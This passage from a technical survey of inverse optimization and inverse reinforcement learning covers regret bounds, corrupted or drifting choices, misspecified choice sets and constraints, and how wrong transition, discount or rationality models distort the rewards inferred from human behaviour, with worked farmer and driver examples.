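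Both of these methods keep every past choice as a constraint on the estimate, so each round takes longer to compute than the last. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, reach d ln T with a method whose computing time per round doesn't grow. They use the online Newton step, which adapts its steps to the directions in which past recommendations and choices differed. Call the left side of the equation above S. For a step size η, the method guarantees, up to constants, that

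S ≤ (d ln T)/η + η × (sum of the squared terms of S).

When the person chooses optimally, no term of S is negative. If no term exceeds B, each squared term is at most B times the term, so the sum of squares is at most B × S. Setting η = 1/(5B) then gives S ≤ 5Bd ln T + S/5, so S, and therefore the regret, is at most on the order of Bd ln T.

No method can guarantee regret below the order of d. Sakaue and colleagues prove this with a sequence in which each of the first d rounds depends on a different weight, which the learner must guess because it cannot be inferred from earlier rounds. Situations drawn at random may not be much easier than those chosen by an adversary. Fatemi and colleagues prove that, for the estimators they study, expected regret can be as high as the order of d log(T/d) even when situations are random.

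### Regret against an imperfect person

Sakaue and colleagues also drop the assumption that the person chooses optimally. Let Δ_T be the person's cumulative suboptimality, the total value lost over T rounds by the person's own failures to choose the best option. The regret is then at most of the order of

d ln T + √(Δ_T d ln T).

A term of S can now be negative, but by no more than the person's loss in that round. This adds at most 2BΔ_T to the limit on the sum of squares and produces the square root in the bound. The best step size now depends on Δ_T, which the learner doesn't know. Sakaue and colleagues therefore use MetaGrad, an existing method that runs about ln T copies of the online Newton step with different step sizes and combines their estimates.

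Suppose a person loses an average of δ per round, so that Δ_T = δT. Dividing the bound by T gives an average regret of at most the order of

(d ln T)/T + √(δ d ln T / T),

which goes to zero as T grows, although the person never improves. This is possible because the benchmark is the person's own choices. Measured against the best available options, the average loss is the average regret plus δ. The table shows both limits for d = 10 and δ = 0.1, with constants set to 1.

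| Rounds | Average loss against the person's choices | Average loss against the best options |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.140 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0039 | 0.1039 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.1004 |

Regret here is measured against the recorded choices, so if a driver loses 2 minutes on every trip by missing the same turn, a navigation system that always recommends the driver's route has no regret. Sakaue and colleagues don't use the best options as the benchmark because recorded choices may bear no relation to θ*, as when a person takes the same default action in every round. The learner then can't learn θ* from the choices, and its loss against the best options can grow in proportion to T.

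The proof lets the person's choices be arbitrary, so θ* doesn't have to be the true objective. The bound holds for any θ in the family, with Δ_T measured by that θ. When the true objective lies outside the family, regret is measured by a stand-in. For the driver who dreads a junction on the town road, suppose the stand-in is w = 1.5, which counts only minutes and kilometres. By that measure, recommending the town road instead of the motorway is an improvement of 5, but with the dread included, it leaves the driver 3 worse off. The bound on measured regret can hold even if this happens on every trip.

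The online result also gives a guarantee for a fixed data set. If decisions come independently from one distribution and each is within δ of optimal, the expected suboptimality loss of the learner's average estimate exceeds that of θ* by at most the order of the average regret. This bound shrinks almost as fast as 1/T when choices are perfect and about as fast as 1/√T when they are imperfect. Even with persistent imperfection, then, the learner eventually explains the person about as well as θ* does, but it needs more data to get there.

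### Occasional errors

People may choose well nearly always but badly now and then, or a few of the records may be wrong. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) counts the corrupted rounds, C, instead of adding up the value lost. It restricts the feasible sets to M-convex sets, in which any two options are linked by exchanges of single units, such as all the ways to choose 3 projects out of 10. If someone chooses projects 1, 2 and 3 when they could have swapped project 3 for project 4, then project 3 must be worth at least as much to them as project 4.

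Without corruption, the regret in this setting is at most of order d log d, regardless of the number of rounds, T. The learner's estimate is the centre of gravity of all weight vectors with entries between 0 and 1 that agree with the comparisons so far. Each wrong recommendation reveals a comparison that the estimate got wrong, which removes at least 1/e, or 37 per cent, of the remaining volume. Each ranking of the d items takes up 1/d! of the original volume, and the learner never removes the part that belongs to the true ranking, so with 10 items it can make at most 32 wrong recommendations in total. For general feasible sets, Oki and Sakaue leave open whether a regret bound can be both independent of T and polynomial in d.

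Corrupted choices can produce comparisons that contradict one another, for example X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Such a cycle means that at least one choice since the last restart was corrupted, so when the learner finds one, it discards all the comparisons and starts again. If C choices are corrupted, there are at most C restarts, so the regret is at most of order (C + 1) d log d. The learner does not need to know C in advance. An undetected corruption does no harm in rounds that give the learner no new comparison.

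The choice of benchmark matters much less here, because at most C of the person's choices are wrong and each is worse than the best option by a limited amount. Regret against the best options therefore has the same bound up to a constant factor. This is the strongest protection against human error among these results, but it depends on errors being rare. With 10 items, each restart allows about 32 more wrong recommendations, so if more than about 3 per cent of choices are corrupted, the bound exceeds the number of rounds and guarantees nothing. The method also requires that the person value no two items equally, because indifference can produce the same cycles as corruption.

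Choices between two single items are also M-convex, and Oki and Sakaue describe them as a simple model of preference feedback. In their model, an uncorrupted person always picks the better item. Under the Boltzmann model used for human feedback, the person has a chance of erring in every close comparison, so C would grow in proportion to T over many such comparisons.

### Preferences that change

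None of the regret bounds so far allows θ* to move. Cha (2025), in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, studies allocation decisions, such as a hospital's assignment of beds, in which the priorities change over time. Cha measures the change by the variation budget V_T, the sum of the distances between successive parameters, and compares the learner's total loss with that of the moving parameters. Under conditions that include convex losses, this dynamic regret is at most of the order of

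√T × (1 + V_T).

A single shock adds a fixed amount to V_T, so the average regret still goes to zero. If the parameters change by a total of 1 over 10,000 rounds, the average regret is at most about 0.02, ignoring constants. Under steady drift, V_T keeps growing: if the parameters move by 0.01 every round, V_T is about 100 after 10,000 rounds, and the bound on the average regret is about 1. After four times as many rounds the bound is about 2, so beyond some point a longer record weakens the guarantee.

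With a complete record, an observer can estimate the whole path of parameters at once and penalize large changes from one period to the next. In Cha's simulations, this was a compromise between a fixed estimate, which adapts too little, and a separate estimate for each period, which varies too much. The penalty reflects an assumption about how fast priorities change. Too strong a penalty makes a hospital's sudden change of policy look gradual, while one that is too weak lets noise in the records pass for a change in priorities.

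The certificate of Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues can also cover some drift. Its proof uses ε₀ only as a limit on the distance between the distribution of the records and the distribution of future decisions, whether that distance comes from noise or from changing preferences. An observer who expects next year's trips to differ from this year's can therefore enlarge ε₀. Doing so raises the certificate, and the observer can't tell from past records how large the increase in ε₀ should be.

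## Wrong assumptions about which choices were available

The certificate, the sample-size bounds and the regret bounds all assume that the observer knows which decisions were available to the person. Suppose the farmer values a hectare of wheat at 0.7 and a hectare of beans at 0.3, and faces the first year's limits on water and labour. The farmer also has only enough seed for 1 hectare of wheat, so x₁ can't exceed 1, but the observer doesn't know this.

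The farmer's best plan is now 1 hectare of wheat and 1.5 of beans. It uses all the water but only 4.5 of the 7 units of labour, so only the water limit binds in the observer's model, and the only weights that explain the planting are 1/3 for wheat and 2/3 for beans. The observer therefore concludes that beans are worth twice as much as wheat, although the farmer values wheat more than twice as much as beans. The model still fits perfectly, with all four losses equal to zero and a coefficient of complementarity of 1.

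Suppose an adviser uses these weights, (1/3, 2/3), in a year with plenty of seed. All the plans that use up the water, from (0, 2) to (2, 1), then score the same, so the adviser may recommend 2 hectares of beans and no wheat. By the farmer's own weights, that plan is worth 0.6, while 2 hectares of wheat and 1 of beans would be worth 1.7.

More data may not expose the mistake. If the water supply varies from 2 to 8 units and the seed limit stays the same, the farmer always plants 1 hectare of wheat and uses the remaining water for beans. The observer infers the same weights, (1/3, 2/3), from every planting, and the bound of Fatemi and colleagues for noiseless data would still hold. The observer can detect the mistake only when the trade-off between the crops changes. In a year when the only limit the observer knows about is 3 hectares of land, the farmer plants 1 hectare of wheat and 2 of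 beans. This implies equal weights, so no single objective explains both kinds of year.

### Missing limits and imaginary ones

An observer can also assume a limit that doesn't exist. If the observer assumes that the seed limit applies, but the farmer has plenty of seed and plants (2, 1), the model rules out the plan the farmer chose, which makes this kind of error easy to detect. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) argue in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* that a robot should fall back on a safe default policy when it observes a choice that its model rules out.

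If the person optimizes exactly, assuming a limit that doesn't exist does little harm as long as that limit allows the observed plan. Suppose the observer wrongly believes that the farmer can plant at most 2 hectares of wheat. The plan (2, 1) is still possible, but it now reaches three limits instead of two, and the range for θ₁ widens from [1/3, 3/4] to [1/3, 1]. The true value stays in the range because the best of all the available plans is also the best of any smaller group that contains it. Leaving out a real limit can exclude the true value, as happened with the seed limit, because the observer assumes that the farmer rejected plans that were actually unavailable.

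A cautious observer could therefore compare each decision only with alternatives that the person certainly had. An observer who is sure only about plans with up to 1 hectare of wheat would infer from (1, 1.5) that θ₁ is between 1/3 and 1, a wide range that includes 0.7. The same approach works under Boltzmann rationality, where the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. The observer then has to leave out any observed choices that aren't on the shorter list.

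### Choice sets in reward learning

A person may not consider every option that is physically available. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

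The problem is worst when the robot learns from demonstrations, because it sees what the person did but has to guess what else they could have done. When the person instead compares two trajectories, the choice set is those two.

Freedman and colleagues assume that the person picks a demonstration c from a real choice set, while the robot updates its beliefs as if the person had picked from an assumed set C:

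P(θ | c) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β r(c, θ)) / Σ exp(β r(c′, θ)), summing over all c′ in C.

A wrong choice set affects only the denominator, which contains the options that the person supposedly turned down. Freedman and colleagues exclude cases where the person chooses something outside the assumed set, since the robot can detect those, and sort the remaining errors into five classes. The classes depend on how the assumed and actual choice sets overlap and on whether the best option in either set, judged by the person's true reward, was actually available.

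| Class | Error in the assumed set | Best option in either set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Omits real options | Real | 0.040 |
| A2 | Adds imaginary options | Real | −0.040 |
| A3 | Omits real options and adds imaginary ones | Real | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds imaginary options | Imaginary | 0.228 |
| B3 | Omits real options and adds imaginary ones | Imaginary | 2.059 |

The farmer's hidden seed limit belongs to class B2. The observer wrongly treats plans with more than 1 hectare of wheat as available, and the best of them, (2, 1), is better than any plan the farmer could actually choose.

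The regrets come from simulations in four 20 × 20 gridworlds. The robot starts in one corner and has 35 steps to reach a goal in the opposite corner, with lava in between. The reward is a weighted sum of the lava encountered, reaching the goal, and time. The robot is given the goal's weight, 2, and infers the other two weights from one demonstration, which is always the best in the person's real choice set. It then plans with its average inferred reward, once using the real set and once using the assumed one. Regret is the true reward lost by using the assumed set, so it is negative when the wrong set happens to produce the better plan. Freedman and colleagues drew the sets at random from demonstrations that are optimal for at least one reward, with 24 trials per class.

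In every class the median regret was zero, because the error usually wasn't large enough to change the robot's plan. The mean regrets for A1 and A2 are equal in size but opposite in sign, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. Suppose a person would make the same choice from set X as from set Y. If X is real and the robot assumes Y, the regret is the return from inference with X minus the return from inference with Y. If Y is real and the robot assumes X, the regret is the negative of that amount. When both cases are equally likely, the expected regret is therefore zero.

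A wrong choice set can help when it includes an unavailable option that the person would have rejected anyway, because the robot gains a correct comparison that the real choice didn't provide. But the theorem averages over errors in both directions, and a developer who lists everything physically possible always errs in the same direction. The theorem also requires the person to make the same choice from either set. The farmer would plant (2, 1) with enough seed and (1, 1.5) without it, so the theorem doesn't apply.

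Freedman and colleagues also measured how spread out the robot's beliefs were. They report that the robot tended to be overconfident when the assumed set was too small (A1) and underconfident when it was too large but the best option was real (A2). This is the reverse of the farmer example, where a shorter list of alternatives widens the range of weights. Freedman and colleagues don't explain why the effect runs in this direction.

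### When the inference points the wrong way

In a fifth gridworld, Freedman and colleagues built in a plausible human bias. The simulated person takes "goal" to mean "end" and considers only demonstrations that finish at the goal. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, so it assumes the person could also have chosen a path that avoids the lava but doesn't finish at the goal. When the person demonstrates a long path through lava, the robot infers that they preferred it to the path without lava. The regret is 0.666, higher than the average in four of the five classes. This is a single constructed case, but the person's choice set and the one the robot assumes differ by only one path.

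The most harmful errors are in class B3, where the assumed set omits real options and adds imaginary ones better than anything the person could do. In one example, the person wants to finish quickly and avoid lava, but can give only two demonstrations, both poor, and chooses the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set doesn't contain the other poor demonstration, and everything else in it is shorter and touches less lava. The person's choice is therefore the worst option in the assumed set, so the robot infers that the person wants to spend as much time and touch as much lava as possible.

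The same thing can happen to the driver if roadworks close both the motorway (25 minutes, 30 km) and the town road (35 minutes, 20 km). Two detours remain, one of 50 minutes and 45 km and the other of 55 minutes and 50 km, and the driver takes the shorter one. The observer, unaware of the closures, has a map that shows the motorway, the town road and the shorter detour. Of these, the detour minimizes minutes + w × kilometres only if w is at most −1.67, so the observer concludes that the driver likes distance enough to accept at least 1.67 more minutes for each extra kilometre. An observer who had ruled out negative values of w would have noticed the problem, because no value would fit. A Boltzmann model gives every listed option some probability, so the observer would see only a poor fit.

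The largest regret in class B3 was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. The mean of 2.059 depends on a few such large regrets and has a standard error of about 1.3.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options when in doubt, which makes B3 less likely and A2 more likely. But a large set can also produce B2, where the person would have taken the imaginary option if it had been real. The observer can't tell A2 from B2 without already knowing what the person wants. Listing only options that were certainly available always leads to A1, which had a mean regret of 0.04. On these figures, this approach looks at least as good as assuming a large set, although the differences between the milder classes are small compared with the variation between trials. Freedman and colleagues also propose that a robot that can ask questions could check its list with the person.

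### Unknown limits and unknown values

An observer who suspects a hidden limit and tries to infer the limits and the objective together can learn almost nothing without further restrictions. The farmer's planting of (1, 1.5) fits any θ₁ from 1/3 to 1 if there is a hidden limit of 1 hectare on wheat, and any θ₁ from 0 to 1/3 if there is a hidden limit of 1.5 hectares on beans. A single hidden limit, on one crop or the other, can therefore make the planting consistent with any pair of nonnegative weights.

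The same trick works for any decision x̂ and any objective θ. The observer adds the constraint θᵀx ≤ θᵀx̂, which rules out every option better than x̂ and so makes x̂ optimal. A person who seems to choose badly can then be explained as doing the best they could under unrecorded limits.

If the limits stay the same over several decisions, some of the information is restored. If the farmer plants (1, 1.5) one year and (0, 2) the next under the same limits, both plans must be equally good, so θ must be (1/3, 2/3) whatever the hidden limits are. If the hidden limits can change from year to year, the two plantings again fit any weights.

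Chan and Kaw (2018), in *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters*, infer both the objective and the constraint coefficients of a linear program from a single decision. The coefficients are how much of each constraint's total supply each activity uses, and the total supplies are treated as known. The equations contain products of unknown coefficients and unknown multipliers, which usually makes such problems hard, but this one has a simple solution. For each constraint, Chan and Kaw compute the smallest slack it could have at the observed decision, given the allowed range of coefficients. They then pick the constraint with the least slack and set the objective perpendicular to it. With m constraints, this means solving m convex programs.

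A variant for unrestricted coefficients finds those closest to prior estimates that make the observed decision exactly optimal. For the surveyor's record of (1.9, 0.9), with equal weight on every constraint, the smallest such change is to the water limit. Its coefficients move from (1, 2) to about (1.13, 2.06), so the record now uses all 4 units. The inferred weights are proportional to these new coefficients, which gives θ₁ ≈ 0.35. This value comes from the crops' water needs and the method's adjustment of the water limit, so it is not evidence that the farmer values beans more than wheat.

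Chan and Kaw also consider people who leave a safety margin, as radiotherapy planners do to allow for the patient's breathing and errors in positioning. An observer who ignores the margin sees a decision inside the feasible set and counts it as suboptimal. If the farmer plans for crops that may need 8.1 per cent more water and 6.1 per cent more labour than average, the planting (1.9, 0.9) uses all the available water and labour in that plan. It is then exactly optimal for every θ₁ from 1/3 to 3/4, the same range that the correct record of (2, 1) gave. The surveyor's error, careless planning and prudence can all produce the same record, and an observer needs outside information about the risks to tell them apart.

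### Learning the limits when the objective is known

Researchers can avoid the joint ambiguity by fixing the objective and learning only the constraints. *Inferring Linear Feasible Regions using Inverse Optimization* (Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh, 2020) gives the example of a dieter who minimizes calories, salt or cost but also has unstated limits, such as little meat or no dairy with certain vegetables. The method looks for linear constraints that allow all the recorded diets and make the best of them optimal. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh object to leaving the objective unspecified too, because the inferred region would then make a decision optimal for some objective, with no way to judge how good the decision was.

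Even if the objective is known, one observed decision isn't enough to infer the constraints, because the inferred constraints might all pass through that decision and leave it as the only feasible one. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh therefore use many decisions and choose among the feasible regions that fit them using a further criterion, such as closeness to a prior guess.

Rejected decisions help to locate the boundary of the feasible region. *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions* (Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi, 2022) uses them to study radiotherapy plans for breast cancer. Planners try to meet clinical guidelines, and an oncologist accepts or rejects each plan. Most accepted plans break at least one guideline, while an oncologist may reject a plan that meets them all. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi look for a convex region that contains every accepted plan and excludes every rejected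 one. Such a region exists only if no rejected plan is a mixture of accepted plans. It needs at most one constraint for each rejected plan, plus one to make the best accepted plan or mixture of plans optimal.

That last constraint simplifies the computation considerably, but it also excludes every plan that would be better by the known objective, so the learned model can match the best past plans but never improve on them. Rejections are also ambiguous. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi treat a rejected plan as infeasible, yet they note that oncologists sometimes reject a plan because they believe a better one is achievable, which is a judgement about quality. If the farmer turns down a plan to grow 2 hectares of wheat, the observer needs to know whether the farmer lacks the seed or dislikes the plan.

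### Recovering a power network

*Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou, 2025) extends this approach to decisions in changing circumstances, again with a known linear objective. The constraints matter, for example, when two generators must meet a demand of 1 unit. If the first costs s per unit and the second 1 − s, the cheapest plan switches abruptly from the first to the second as s passes 0.5. An observer who ignores the constraints and fits a quadratic cost gets a plan that changes gradually with s instead of switching.

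Ren and colleagues represent the available choices as a simple shape, such as a triangle, and learn from data how it moves and stretches as circumstances change. The optimal decision is then the corner that is best under the known objective. They adapt both the suboptimality loss and the predictability loss to penalize observed decisions that fall outside the learned region. Each loss is zero exactly when the observed decision is optimal in the learned model.

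Tests of the method used a simulated power system with five regions, three power plants and five transmission lines. The observer saw the costs, the demands and each plant's output in 100 cases, but not the flows along the lines. In one experiment, where the observer knew nothing about the constraints, the predictability loss on 200 new cases fell from 3.20 with a three-cornered shape to 1.58 with a nine-cornered one. The quadratic cost had a loss of 2.58, so it predicted better than the simplest shape but worse than the richer ones.

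In a second experiment, the observer knows the capacities and the locations of plants and demand, and must work out which regions are connected by lines. Five regions allow 10 possible lines and therefore 1,024 networks. Ren and colleagues solved the problem in 23.5 seconds and estimate that the enumeration method of Aswani and colleagues would take about 45 minutes. The recovered network fits the training data with zero loss, but has four lines instead of the true network's five.

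Both networks account for every recorded output, so an observer who only wants to predict similar cases can use either one. The difference could matter if a line failed. If four lines connect all five regions, losing any one splits the network in two, whereas a fifth line could provide another route. The observer can't learn this from records in which no line ever failed.

For problems with whole-number decisions, Kitaoka (2025), in *Inverse Mixed-Integer Programming*, proposes learning the constraints first and then the objective. In the later paper on outperformance, Kitaoka reports a guarantee that the expected suboptimality loss of this approach is at most of order √(d/N), where d is the number of weights and N the number of decisions. With 20 weights and constants set to 1, the bound is 0.1 for 2,000 decisions and 0.01 for 200,000. The guarantee assumes that every observed decision is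 optimal. It also bounds only the loss, which can be zero for more than one combination of weights and constraints. In the farmer example, the loss is zero with weights (0.7, 0.3) and a seed limit, and also with weights (1/3, 2/3) and no seed limit.

### Wrong transition models

In sequential decisions, the transition probabilities define the feasible set because they are the coefficients of the flow constraints. If a road leads to the airport but the observer's map shows it leading to the harbour, the observer will wrongly assume that the driver could have taken it to the harbour.

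Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error of this kind can make the inferred reward badly wrong. In their setting, the reward can depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. Suppose a driver can take a short cut over a swing bridge that is open to cars half the time, and gets an extra reward of 100 for finding it open and −100 for finding it closed. The extra reward averages zero, so it doesn't affect the driver's choices. An observer who thinks the bridge is open 51 per cent of the time will value the same extra reward at 2 per attempt. With payoffs of 10,000 and −10,000, the value rises to 200. The effect of this one-percentage-point error on the inferred reward grows with the payoffs and has no upper limit.

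The theorem covers every behavioural model in which people respond only to the expected reward of each action, including exact optimality, Boltzmann rationality and entropy maximization. Skalse and Abate measure the error with a distance between rewards that ignores differences that never change the ranking of policies. This distance runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the two rewards are almost unrelated. If the assumed transitions differ from the true ones at all, no method based on these models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, whichever environment the observer evaluates the reward in. The transitions in that environment must differ from the assumed ones, the true ones or both. Some change to the reward therefore has no effect on behaviour under the assumed or the true transitions but a large effect in the environment used for evaluation.

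Skalse and Abate's theorem is compatible with the finding of Metelli and colleagues that a small error in the transitions moves the feasible reward set only slightly. That finding is about the set as a whole, while the theorem is about the single reward that the observer ends up with. The theorem also describes the worst case over all possible rewards, including ones with huge, opposing payoffs for chance events. A narrow family of rewards, such as those given by the formula minutes + w × kilometres, can be far less sensitive. Suppose the short cut is 8 km long and takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open and 30 if it is closed, while the main road is 6 km long and takes 22 minutes. If a driver takes the short cut, the observer can infer that w is at most 1 if the bridge is open half the time, and at most 1.1 if it is open 51 per cent of the time. The formula excludes the extreme rewards in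 the theorem, but this protection depends on the formula being right.

Some researchers try to learn the transitions or design methods that tolerate errors in them. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi cite 2022 work by Ghatrani and Ghate on inferring unknown transition probabilities as part of the constraints. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 algorithm that Viano and colleagues designed to be robust when the assumed dynamics are wrong.

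A mismatch can also arise when the learner has a different body or machine from the expert. Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, study systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, with costs that penalize the squares of both. Suppose an expert drives a vehicle that, without steering, keeps 90 per cent of any drift from its lane each second, and the expert's steering reduces this to 80 per cent. A second vehicle keeps only 70 per cent without steering. To reproduce the expert's 80 per cent, its controller would have to use effort to make the drift last longer, which cannot be optimal under any cost that penalizes drift and effort separately.

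Nguyen and Dao solve the problem by adding a term to the cost function that depends on drift and steering together. They also design a single cost function for a whole population of slightly different systems, and in simulations of a power system their approach is more robust to errors in the model. This is useful for imitation, but it doesn't recover what the expert wanted. They add the extra term because the second system differs from the expert's, and it need not correspond to any of the expert's own goals.

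### Inferring forbidden actions

In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, researchers fix the reward and infer which states or actions are off limits. If the person optimizes exactly, researchers can infer a prohibition only from a better option that the person never takes, because the person would avoid a worse option even if it were allowed.

Under Boltzmann rationality, a person's never taking an option is some evidence that it is prohibited. Suppose the observer knows that w is 0.8 and β is 0.5, so the driver would take the motorway 73 per cent of the time and the town road 27 per cent if both were open. Ten trips, all by motorway, have a probability of about 4 per cent if both roads are open and 100 per cent if the town road is closed to this driver. The data therefore favour a closure by about 23 to 1, even though the driver may have preferred the motorway each time. Ruling out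 an unused option always raises the probability of the observed choices, so a method that only maximizes this probability would treat everything the person hasn't done as forbidden. To avoid this, the observer needs a penalty or a prior probability for each prohibition.

The conclusion also depends on the reward being right. Suppose the driver takes the town road ten times in a row. Under the assumed w, the probability of this with both roads open is about 1 in 500,000, so the observer will be almost certain that the motorway is closed. But if the driver's true w is 1.5, the probability with both roads open is about 45 per cent. The observer has then mistaken the driver's preference for a road closure, and a navigation system that relies on the result would never offer this driver the motorway, even when the town road is blocked.

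## Wrong models of how people choose

Even with the right family of objectives, a complete map and perfect records, an observer can misread a person by assuming the wrong link between what the person wants and what they do. How much this misleads the observer depends on whether the person's errors are random or systematic. Random errors are unrelated to the situation and average out over many decisions, which is roughly what Aswani and colleagues assume about the noise in their data. Systematic errors recur whenever the situation does. For example, an impatient person keeps choosing early rewards, a driver with a habit keeps taking the usual road, and a driver who wrongly believes a bridge is closed avoids it every day.

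Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, such as loss aversion and inconsistency over time. A method that treats these errors as noise infers the wrong preferences.

### A perfect fit to an impatient person

Suppose a person can have a reward of 1 now or 1.5 one step later, and has a discount factor of 0.5. The later reward is worth 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 to this person now, so the person takes the 1. An observer who knows the value of the immediate reward but not the later one assumes a discount factor of 0.95. The observer infers that 0.95 times the later reward is at most 1, so the later reward is at most about 1.05. This is well below the true value of 1.5, but the model fits the observed choice perfectly and correctly predicts that the person will make the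 same choice tomorrow.

Allowing for noisy choices doesn't correct the error. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 2 takes the immediate reward about 62 per cent of the time. An observer who knows β can work out from this rate that the later reward's discounted value is 0.75. But if the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.95 when the person's is 0.5, they will estimate the undiscounted reward at 0.79, about half its true value of 1.5.

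A different kind of choice would reveal the error. If the person chooses between the later reward, worth 1.5, and another worth 1.2 that arrives at the same time, the discount rate is irrelevant and an exact optimizer takes the reward worth 1.5. No value at or below 1.05 for that reward can explain this choice, so the observer learns that the model is wrong, but not why.

People may also appear to choose badly because the observer lacks information they had. A doctor, for example, may choose a treatment because of something they saw at the bedside that nobody recorded. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such gaps can make near-optimal actions look suboptimal and distort the learned reward. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear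 optimal.

### What it means for a model to be robust

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The observer assumes one function, f, but the person follows another, g. With unlimited data, the observer sees the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and settles on a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if every such R′ is equivalent to R*, f can explain every policy that g produces, and the observer would recover a reward equivalent to R* if f were correct.

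Two reward functions can be equivalent in a weaker sense, if they have the same optimal policies, or in a stronger sense, if they rank all policies in the same order.

Exact optimality fails the stronger standard even when it is the correct model, because rewards that rank policies differently can share an optimal policy. It can meet the weaker standard if the person takes each optimal action some of the time, so that the observer sees them all. Even then, it is not robust to any misspecification. Suppose it were robust to some g. The observer finds an R′ with f(R′) = g(R*), and robustness means that R′ and R* have the same optimal actions. Since f depends only on which actions are optimal, f(R′) = f(R*), and therefore g(R*) = f(R*). This holds for every R*, so g = f and the model was not misspecified.

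The assumption of Boltzmann rationality works for a much wider range of decision-makers under the weaker standard. The observer recovers the right optimal policies from anyone who takes every action with nonzero probability and the best action most often, even if the frequencies of the other actions don't follow the Boltzmann formula.

Suppose a driver can take three routes to work, a motorway worth 3, a town road worth 2 and a country lane worth 0. The driver takes the motorway on 60 per cent of days, the lane on 30 per cent out of habit, and the town road on 10 per cent. An observer who assumes the driver is Boltzmann-rational correctly infers that the motorway is best, but also infers that the lane is better than the town road. A navigation system that uses this inferred reward works well while the motorway is open, but when the motorway closes, it sends the driver down the lane instead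 of the better town road.

Under the stronger standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong value of β. The choice probabilities depend on β multiplied by the reward, so an observer who assumes half the true β infers a reward twice as large, which ranks policies in the same order. This holds only if the true β is the same in every state. If a driver chooses more carefully in town than in the country, the observer may get the ranking wrong.

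Under the stronger standard, the maximum entropy model is also robust only to a wrong weight on entropy. Skalse and Abate place it between the other two models in overall robustness. A person who values entropy may often choose a slightly worse action because it leaves more options open later, so the most frequent action isn't always the best.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats a wrong noise level as a rescaled reward and bounds its effect. Under the learner's model, the expert's shortfall is at most proportional to the square of the relative error in β, so a 10 per cent error contributes a factor of 0.01 to the bound and a 20 per cent error contributes a factor of 0.04.

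### Almost the right discount rate

Even a tiny error in the discount rate is more dangerous than a wrong β. Skalse and Abate explain this with a three-state environment, whose states could be a driver's home, a café and work. The driver can go straight to work or stop at the café first. If we add 0.9x to the reward for reaching the café and subtract x from the reward for leaving it, the two changes cancel for any x when the driver's discount rate is 0.9, because this is potential shaping.

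At a discount rate of 0.95, the two amounts don't cancel, and going through the café loses 0.05x. If x is 1,000, the loss is 50, which could outweigh everything else in the reward. If x is −1,000, going through the café gains 50. The driver behaves the same way in both cases, so an observer who assumes a rate of 0.95 draws the same conclusion. That conclusion must be badly wrong in at least one case when judged at a rate of 0.95.

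Skalse and Abate later found that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, though they had presumed in their first paper that it would give one. Showing this required a measure of how far apart two rewards are. Ordinary distance is unsuitable because multiplying a reward by 100 moves it a long way without changing any preference, while a very small reward and its negative are close together but represent opposite preferences.

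Skalse and Abate instead use the distance from their theorem on wrong transitions, which is called STARC and takes three steps to compute:

1. Replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping or by shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average.
2. Rescale both results to length 1.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between them.

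A distance of 1 means that two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, and most pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5. The worst-case loss from optimizing one reward instead of the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, is small if and only if the distance is small. For the driver with three routes, the distance between the true reward and the Boltzmann observer's estimate is 0.63. The estimate is further from the true reward than an unrelated reward typically is, even though it identifies the best route.

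If the assumed discount rate differs at all from the true one, and the person's actions affect where they end up, no method based on the standard behavioural models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the estimated and true rewards. This is because, as in the café example, two true rewards can be almost 1 apart and still produce the same behaviour, so any single estimate must be at least about 0.5 from one of them.

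Published estimates of how quickly people discount the future vary widely, so an observer is unlikely to have the rate exactly right. The rate may not even be constant, since behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, with more impatience about short delays than about long ones. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting.

As with wrong transitions, considering only a narrow family of rewards can be much safer if the family contains the true one. In the first example, the only unknown was the value of the later reward. If the person's true discount rate were 0.9, choosing the immediate reward would imply that the later one is worth at most 1.11. An observer who assumed 0.95 would put the limit at 1.05, which is about 5 per cent too low.

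### Small changes in behaviour

Skalse and Abate also consider a person whose policy is always within some small distance of the model's prediction. They prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann and maximum entropy models, can then guarantee any bound below 1 on the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards. An arbitrarily small change in behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences almost completely.

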